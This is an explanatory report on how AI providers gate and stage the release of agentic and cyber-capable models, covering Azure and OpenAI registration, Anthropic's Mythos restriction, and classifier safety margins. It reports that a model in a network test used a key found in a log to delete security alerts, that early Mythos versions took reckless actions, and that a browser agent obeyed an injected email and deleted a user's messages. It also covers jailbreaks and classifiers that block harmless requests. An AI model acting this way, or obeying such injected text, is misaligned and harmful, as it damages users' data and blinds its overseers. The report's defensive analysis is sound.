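# Access gating and staged release of high-capability agentic AI models: registration, approval and regional availability

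## What gated access and staged release mean

Gated access means offering an artificial intelligence (AI) model only to users whom its provider or a government has approved. Staged release means making a model available in planned steps, each of which reaches more users or exposes more of the model's capability than the last. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these practices for models that operate computers or find flaws in software. Customers usually have to fill out a form and wait for approval. The provider has to decide whom to admit and, later, when to stop requiring approval.

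Most of these models are agentic, meaning they carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, software or a computer, with little human direction. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) defines agents more loosely as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". A chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, but an agentic model can open the mail program, send the letter and enter the refund in the accounts, so its mistakes and its user's bad intentions take effect without anyone else having to act.

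Some of these models' abilities are also dual-use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack. The standard example is finding software vulnerabilities, which lets a company repair flaws in its own product but also lets an intruder use the same flaws to break in. Because both uses depend on the same skill, a provider can't easily remove the harmful one, but it can choose who gets access.

### The terms and how they differ

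A provider can choose who uses a model only if it keeps control of the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission. Under structured access, users never possess the weights and instead work through a service the developer controls, usually via an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can then log requests, refuse them or close an account. Structured access isn't itself a gate, since many such services admit anyone with a credit card, but a gate is hard to enforce without it.

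Gated release can hinder outside researchers who need to examine the models. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, credits gated release with limiting the spread of dual-use capabilities. But its literature analysis and interviews with AI researchers found that insufficient access to relevant models frequently limits research, and that the access researchers need varies greatly between research areas. The paper proposes a special research API that provides the minimum access each kind of study requires. This seems a fair compromise, but someone must still decide who counts as a researcher.

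A preview is a version that a provider offers before, or instead of, general availability, usually with limits on who may use it. General availability means that any paying customer in a supported country can use the model without special approval. Cloud companies use both labels more loosely, which confuses people. Microsoft, which sells models from many developers through its Azure cloud, defines a preview as a model whose weights and interface might change and which might never become generally available. This definition doesn't restrict who may use the model. In June 2026 Microsoft listed eight of Anthropic's Claude models as previews, but marked only one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, as a "gated research preview".

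A model listed as "generally available" in a cloud catalogue may also require registration. Microsoft required it for gpt-5-codex, an OpenAI programming model, when the model launched in September 2025. Yet its retirement date on Azure is eighteen months after that launch, the lifespan Microsoft gives to generally available models.

A preview label indicates how much notice customers can expect before a model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired and retiring models.

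Providers can gate access by invitation or by application. An allow-list is a list of named organisations that may use a model. The provider draws it up by invitation, so outsiders cannot apply. In a trusted access program, users apply, and the provider verifies them before unlocking capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. The general public may already be using the same model with its riskiest functions switched off.

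A staged release happens in steps over time, and a provider can stage a release without gating it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, by publishing larger and larger versions. A provider can also gate a model without staging its release, for example by approving fifty companies and never adding another.

### Who, where and for what

A provider can restrict who can use a model, where they can use it and for which tasks. To control who can use it, the provider requires users to register with their identity and then approves or rejects each one.

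A provider offers its service only in some countries. Cloud customers must also choose a region, a geographic group of data centres, in which to deploy the model, and the provider may make a model available in only a few regions.

An access tier is a level of approval that determines which tasks a user may do and under what conditions. A hospital's security team might have permission to look for flaws in its own network but not to write working attacks. OpenAI also has usage tiers, which are easy to confuse with access tiers but limit how much traffic an API customer may send. A customer's usage tier rises automatically as they send more requests and spend more money, so it is weak evidence of what they intend to do.

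Passing one access check doesn't satisfy the others. An approved company may find that the model isn't available in its usual region, or that its access tier doesn't permit the task it had planned.

### A worked example: computer-use-preview

On March 11, 2025, OpenAI released computer-use-preview, a model that operates a computer through its screen. The same model powered Operator, an agent in ChatGPT. Microsoft also offered it on Azure that month, and the two companies gated access to it in different ways.

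Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* describes how the model works in a loop with the developer's program. The program sends the model a task, such as checking the news on a search site, and the size of the display. The model replies with an action, often a request for a screenshot at first. Once it has the screenshot, it returns another action, such as a left click 135 pixels across and 193 down, or text to type. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model stops returning actions. Because the developer's code carries out every action, the developer decides whether the machine being operated is a sealed test environment or the office accounts computer.

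In its launch announcement, OpenAI grouped the dangers into misuse, model errors and "frontier risks", and said it had done extra safety testing because the API let the model work on whole operating systems as well as in a browser. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks, the model succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for humans. It did better in browsers, scoring 87% on the WebVoyager benchmark. OpenAI recommended human oversight for work on operating systems. Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* also warned about prompt injection, in which malicious instructions in a web page or document take control of the model, and told developers to keep the tool on virtual machines with no access to sensitive data.

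On Azure, customers had to register, and Microsoft granted access according to eligibility criteria that it did not list in the guide. Customers who already had approval for other restricted models had to apply again for this one. This was a deliberate choice, since Microsoft let earlier approvals for models like gpt-5 carry over when gpt-5-codex came out six months later. Microsoft did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that it thought a model that can operate a computer needed a separate review, but that is a guess.

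After approval, the customer still had to create a deployment in one of three regions (East US 2, Sweden Central or South India). An unofficial tracker, *computer-use-preview*, counted 31 Azure regions, so the model was available in about a tenth of them. The restriction was looser than it sounds because it applied to the location of the customer's Azure resource rather than the customer's own location. On the type of deployment used for this model, Microsoft could also process prompts in any region where the model was deployed. The limit would have mattered most to an organisation whose data may not leave its own country. Microsoft may have had reasons other than safety for choosing only three regions, since it also limits new customers in particular regions to protect service for existing ones.

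There was almost no gate on tasks. Microsoft's guide set no access tiers, and an approved customer got the whole model. Instead, Microsoft describes three automatic checks that applied to every user. They looked for hostile instructions in the screenshot, web addresses unrelated to the conversation, and sensitive sites. When a check fired, the developer's program had to send back an acknowledgement before the model would continue. Microsoft told developers to have a person make that decision, but the documented interface required only the acknowledgement, so a careless developer could have written code to send it automatically.

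On OpenAI's own API, the announcement offered the model to "select developers" in usage tiers 3 to 5. It named no region and linked to no application form. *computer-use-preview*, OpenAI's reference page for the model, lists it as "Not supported" for free users and for tiers 1 and 2. Tiers 3, 4 and 5 all have a limit of 3,000 requests a minute, so spending past tier 3 didn't raise the limit. Reaching tier 3 didn't guarantee access.

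### What the refused developers reported

Users soon complained on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *Access to computer-use model*, a developer on tier 3 asked how to get access and said that OpenAI's support staff had not helped. Another user answered that there was no way to gain access, "only to be pre-selected". A third, also on tier 3, said they used OpenAI only sometimes and had received access right away.

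*What are criterias to access the computer-use-preview besides tier 3 api?* describes a developer who bought tier 3 mainly to use this model. Two weeks later, the API still returned an error indicating that the model did not exist or that the developer had no access to it. The same post mentions companies that had passed OpenAI's verification and still had no access. A forum regular replied that OpenAI applied an undisclosed "trust tier" based on things like an organisation's age and usage, and suggested emailing support with the organisation's ID. In a third thread, *New tools for building agents*, which shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, one developer saw the model appear in the list of available models and disappear a few hours later.

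These are a handful of posts by people with a grievance, and developers who got access had little reason to write, so the posts can't show how many developers OpenAI refused, or why. The "trust tier" is one user's theory. The posts do establish that the published condition was necessary but not sufficient, as the word "select" had implied, though one poster admitted to missing it. The damage came from publishing a condition that people could pay to meet, as some did, while keeping the deciding condition private.

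Azure's version was also opaque about its criteria, but it had a registration form. Andersen (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Responses API with computer-use-preview*, described getting a similar error in May 2025, which indicated only that the deployment did not exist. He found the form the same day. A Microsoft moderator then confirmed that developers must register, wait for approval, and then create the deployment before they can call the model. Anyone running a gated release could easily improve on both error messages, neither of which indicated that an approval was missing.

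### What became of the model

The preview seems never to have reached general availability. In *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, a developer working for an enterprise client on Azure reported being notified that the model would retire on January 14, 2026. Microsoft then moved the date to April, and the developer found no named replacement. Microsoft was still asking new users to register in May 2026, but by June the model was no longer on its retirement schedule. OpenAI announced on April 22, 2026 that it would close the model, and did so on July 23, naming the general-purpose gpt-5.6-terra as the substitute. The three months' notice was much longer than the two weeks OpenAI's policy allows. The model's reference page still listed the lower usage tiers as unsupported after OpenAI had marked the model as deprecated.

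By then computer use had moved into general models. On March 5, *Introducing GPT-5.4 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that a model with computer use built in would soon reach Foundry, Azure's model catalogue. OpenAI's *Computer use* explained how developers could migrate from the old preview. By October 2026 OpenAI recommended having its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to control the screen, so that one reply could include many actions.

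Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra on Azure through a Limited Access Program on September 3, 2026. By September 14, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), described the model as generally available to all customers. The earlier restriction on computer use applied to only one model, so a developer whom OpenAI had turned away in March 2025 could buy the same ability in another model on Azure, without special approval, by September 2026 at the latest.

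### Restricted releases of 2026

- **By June 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview, which Microsoft listed on Azure as a gated research preview.
- **August 7, 2026:** Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, two access tiers for approved security defenders, which OpenAI's *Changelog* records alongside the model gpt-5.6-cyber.
- **September 3, 2026:** GPT-6 Astra on Azure, through the Limited Access Program.
- **November 5, 2026:** notice from OpenAI that gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, an earlier cybersecurity model, will close on February 1, 2027.

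## Deciding whether to hold a model back

AI companies normally put a finished model on general sale, but they have given two reasons for holding one back. The first is misuse, where a customer uses the model to harm other people. The second is that the agent could do damage its user never asked for, because it makes a mistake or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Critics suspect other motives too, mainly scarce computing capacity, cost and publicity.

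### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the same day that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes what led to that decision. Early signs in training suggested that the model was very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so, before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on February 24. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The company says it restricted the model "largely" because of these abilities.

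Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. The first requires identifying a line of code that can go wrong, and the second requires writing a working program that uses the flaw, for example to take over the machine. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's security researchers, says that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the company's main reasons for the restricted release, and that the greatest concern was that it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

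### What the tests found

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, had fixed them in the next version. Using the old version, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, 250 in all, to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model built a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

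Anthropic qualifies the figure of 181 in two ways. First, the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which stops a hostile web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would still have had to get through the sandbox. Second, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and it exploited four different bugs overall, compared with one for Opus 4.6. So the model was much better at writing exploits, but the test doesn't show that it could exploit most of the flaws it was given.

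Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. They also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the model could let more people carry out attacks.

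CyberGym is weaker evidence. In each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, a model gets a description of a known flaw in open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Anthropic reported scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap to nine points. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models are close to the highest score the benchmark allows. CyberGym mostly measures whether a model can trigger a flaw, which was not what worried Anthropic most.

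The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

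However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but Epoch AI notes a later result from the institute in which the version given to partners finished it in three of ten attempts.

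Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. Participating companies reported many more serious vulnerabilities after the launch, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

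This pattern supports Anthropic's decision more than sceptics might expect. The evidence is strongest for exploit building, the skill that attackers need most. Defenders left off the list could still search for flaws with generally available models, and Carlini and colleagues advised them to do so, saying that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. But those defenders went without a model that could write an exploit to prove that a suspected flaw was real, which saves the people who check reports a lot of work.

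### Did Anthropic's safety framework require it?

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under it, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remain low. The system card covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter, outside that assessment.

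This could be seen as a failure of the policy, since it did not cover the danger that the company itself took most seriously. A more generous reading is that the policy covers only the most extreme harms, and that Anthropic saw the cyber risk as serious but of a different kind. Either way, the restriction was voluntary. Given the same test results, Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale without breaking its policy on this point. I think the evidence justified the decision, but outsiders can't count on a company to make the same choice next time if no written rule requires it.

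### The head start and Project Glasswing

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should get such a model first. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but later became standard defensive tools. They expect language models to do the same, because developers will eventually be able to fix bugs before they ship new code. In the short term, though, the world runs on old code full of flaws, and attackers could gain the advantage if companies release such models carelessly. A restricted release gives defenders time to repair the most important systems.

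The argument depends on whether defenders can fix enough vulnerabilities before attackers get similar tools. At the launch, software makers had not yet patched over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Part of the delay arose because professional reviewers check Anthropic's reports before they go to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. By that estimate, the head start would last about seven to thirteen months from the April launch.

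Publishing a patch also carries a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public fix into a working exploit without human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. A head start therefore does little to help an organisation that installs updates months late, and may even leave it worse off.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted release. It names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical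 software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Most outsiders could not apply, but maintainers of open-source software could request access through a separate program. When Anthropic later added partners, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is reasonable because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, but this doesn't help a hospital with flaws in software that only it uses.

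Anthropic used classifiers to monitor partners' requests for three categories of use, ranging from vulnerability detection, which is usually harmless, to building computer worms, which is almost always harmful. It did not block risky requests, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. This made the choice of partners the main safeguard. Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Opus model. It gave no date or test score at which the restriction would end.

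### OpenAI's threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had made a similar decision two months earlier, but with a written rule. Its Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company will not release a model rated "High" in a risk area until it has put safeguards in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

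No test directly measures whether a model deserves a High rating, so OpenAI uses what it calls canary thresholds on three tests: professional capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on web applications, and multi-step attacks on an emulated network. A model must pass all three to be rated High, but passing them doesn't prove that it deserves the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

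The biggest change was on the emulated network, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so the score indicates what a patient attacker might achieve but is a poor measure of reliability. In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI had left that route open by mistake and then closed it.

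The outcome under OpenAI's rule can depend on small differences. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill that OpenAI associates with the web application test. The two models scored 87% and 90% on that test. Each model ran 34 challenges three times, so the difference was about three runs out of 102.

Irregular, an outside security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, calls the model's High rating conservative in its *Model Evaluation*. The model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's hardest test. Mythos Preview later scored 29.2% on it, according to figures that Epoch AI collected and that Irregular confirmed were comparable between companies. These results are probably the best single measure of the gap between the two models.

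The restrictions differed even more. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3-Codex on its first day, February 5, 2026. Goldman reports that OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the verification program, which launched the same day as the model.

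OpenAI's rule had two advantages. It took effect before anyone had proved the danger, and outsiders could read and dispute the definition and the test results. But the rule required only safeguards and left OpenAI to judge how strict they should be. Anthropic, which had no such rule for cyber risk, imposed a far stricter limit on a more capable model. A threshold can force a company to decide, but the company still has to match the restriction to the danger.

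### When the agent itself is the risk

An agent can do harm even when its user means well. OpenAI warns in the same system card that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete files the user wanted to keep. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a task. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable agent harder work and watch it less. This worry led to the 24-hour review before staff got the model, but it was not the main reason for keeping the model from the public.

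Hidden instructions (prompt injection) have led to restrictions more directly. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model read pages, click and fill in forms in a user's browser. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a pilot with 1,000 Max plan subscribers chosen from a waitlist. Anthropic looked for people who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose computers were not safety-critical.

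Before the pilot, testers tried 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded without the new defences. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Anthropic then improved the agent's instructions, blocked it from risky types of site such as financial services, and began testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. The testers used an autonomous mode that asks for fewer confirmations, so attacks may have succeeded less often against a user who approved each risky action.

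An attack success rate of one in nine is high for a product that can read someone's email, and Anthropic said it wanted the figure much closer to zero before a wider release. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, repeated that he expected the whole idea of a browser agent to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to make safe. He did give Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

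Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025, and to its other paid plans on December 18. It said the November decision took its improved defences into account. In 2026 it made the extension generally available. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test still worked against the company's newer models. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks written by professional testers.

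| Test | What was tested | Attack success before added defences | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Four browser-specific attack types, August 2025 | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 with the defences of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 with the defences of 2026 | 3.8% | 0% |

The third row shows that skilled attackers would have succeeded about one time in six against the best defences available in the month Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber. Anthropic did not have this figure at the time because it had not yet built the harder test. A provider that widens access because of a low attack success rate should therefore check how skilled the attackers in its test were.

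It should also ask how many attempts the attackers had. In a separate test of computer use, a single attack on Mythos Preview succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. When attackers had 200 attempts to refine their method, they succeeded at least once for 14% to 21% of their goals, and the added safeguards made no difference to that. The newer results for Chrome are much better. Fable 5 did worst of the newer models in the harder test, and its rate was still only 0.3%, though Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

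Low attack rates don't reassure everyone. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes bugs, which a vendor can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch removes. An agent logged in to a company's accounts can do whatever its user can do there. The customer therefore has good reason to limit what the agent can reach, whatever the provider decides about release.

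Gating works differently against malicious web pages than against misuse. The likely victims are the browser agent's users, and the attacker never has to apply for access, so checking applicants' identities would not have stopped these attacks. A waitlist was still a sensible choice, because a small pilot limits how many people can be hurt and lets the provider learn from real attacks. Providers can also restrict the agent instead of its users. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of its Codex coding agent without internet access, then let users enable that access for each project.

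### Computing capacity, cost and publicity

Some critics think companies restrict models for commercial reasons and present this as caution. Anthropic's wording does not rule out other motives, since the system card qualifies its explanation with "largely" and Cheng and colleagues call exploit building "one of" the main motivations.

There is only weak evidence that a shortage of computing capacity influenced Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. On May 8, 2026, a *Fortune* headline by Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic had grown 80-fold in a quarter and was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope. A company in that position might well have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone, but the headline appeared a month after the decision and doesn't connect the growth to it. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement gives only security reasons and makes wider release depend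 on better safeguards, without mentioning more computing capacity. A shortage could still have made an already justified restriction easier to accept.

Cost is a weaker explanation for holding the model back. A provider can charge more for a model that is expensive to run, and Anthropic set a price for participants on the first day. The $100 million in credits also seems odd for a company trying to save money, although credits cost a provider less than their face value.

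A high price would not have kept attackers out either, because a criminal gang could afford to attempt a network attack or develop an exploit with the model. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack. That many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's price for participants, depending on the mix of input and output. Carlini and colleagues report that one complete exploit for the Linux operating system cost under $2,000.

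The publicity theory has more support. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes one such warning, a draft post leaked early through a misconfigured publishing system, which predicted models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. OpenAI had also set a precedent by at first withholding GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same comparison, but argues in *Claude Mythos* that this time the danger was specific, because anyone with a credit card could have obtained exploits for nearly all the world's software.

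Anthropic had anticipated some of the doubt. Carlini and colleagues admitted that their claims were hard to verify while the flaws remained unpatched, so they published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of reports they were keeping secret. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that it matches the hash and so existed in April. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but its warning could still be true, and outsiders can test that much more easily than they can test its motive.

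### Questions to answer before restricting a model

- Which ability is dangerous, and how much better is the model at it than anything already on sale? A general claim that a model is "powerful" gives no guidance on what to restrict.
- How realistic were the tests? The provider should know whether the targets had working defences, how many attempts the model or attacker had, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the results.
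- Who would cause the harm? If the answer is a dishonest customer, the provider has to vet applicants. If it is a stranger attacking the customer, vetting won't help and a small pilot might.
- Would a narrower limit work? The provider could block certain requests, delay API access or turn off the agent's internet connection, and let everyone else use the model.
- What will the approved users do with the time, and can they finish before rivals release something similar?
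- Which written rule requires the restriction, and what result would end it? If no rule applies, the provider should say who made the decision.
- Would the company still restrict the model if it had plenty of computing capacity? If not, it should tell customers that capacity is part of the reason.

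## Setting what each group of users may do

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026. This kept the model's hacking skills from attackers, but it also meant ordinary customers could not use it for programming, research and office work, most of which is harmless. A provider can avoid this by selling the model to everyone with safeguards that block risky tasks, then relaxing those safeguards for approved users.

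On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

The drawback is that the public model has all the dangerous abilities of the restricted one, and only the safeguards stop anyone with an account from using them. Tiers also give AI companies power over the security industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they now compete on access to models too, and that the AI companies help decide who gets it.

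A provider can also withhold access to the model and give customers only its results. Since August 2026, Anthropic has used Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. A list of flaws in widely used open-source code would still be useful to an attacker, so it matters that the product is meant for code the customer owns.

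### How Fable and Mythos share one model

Fable and Mythos have identical weights. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026, and cost the same. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's safeguards made its general release possible.

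The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests to Fable for signs of a potentially harmful task and also check Fable's output. If they flag something, they stop Fable from responding, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify users when this happens.

For Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. Most Claude applications do this automatically, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* tells API customers to set up the fallback themselves. The weaker model may still decline, but a harmless question that looked suspicious will often get a usable answer.

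Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for patterns of misuse, so that an attacker who gets past one defence may fail at another.

Anthropic has changed which tasks it blocks since the first release. Fable 5 blocked requests to find security vulnerabilities because that work is dual-use. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block riskier work such as building exploits. Keeping that block fits the evidence from Mythos Preview, whose biggest advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities.

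### The safety margin

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe, and it calls this band a safety margin.

Suppose users send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts.

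| Blocking starts at | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 400 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 350 more harmless ones, or about 23 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 20 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 1,100 harmless ones, or 275 for each harmful request stopped. At that point, 94% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. A provider might still accept this if one missed request could lead to an attack on a hospital. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

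The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which make the classifiers rate a request as safer than it is. In the invented example, suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request from 90 to 60. The request gets through if blocking starts at 80, but not if it starts at 50. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by June 30 had reached only tasks inside the margin or close to it, not the most harmful ones.

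Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Later that month, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were out of service because of US export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

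Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate probably varies widely between users. Someone who uses Fable to edit marketing copy may never see a block, while a security engineer may see several a day. The figure also includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, yet produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Both can be true because, in the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". That excludes harmless requests inside the margin, which Anthropic does intend to block. In June, Anthropic had used the same term for requests inside the margin. Under the newer definition, false positives could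 fall while the number of harmless requests blocked stayed the same or rose.

### What the published scores show

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes benchmark results for both versions, but gives scores for both on only one test. The Fable score was measured with safeguards on. The table adds Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model that is also on general sale.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
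|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research by an agent) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | not given | 76.3% | 67.6%, safeguards off |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | not given | 89.6% | 81.3%, safeguards off |
| De novo binder design (protein design) | not given | 85.1% | 82.6%, safeguards off |

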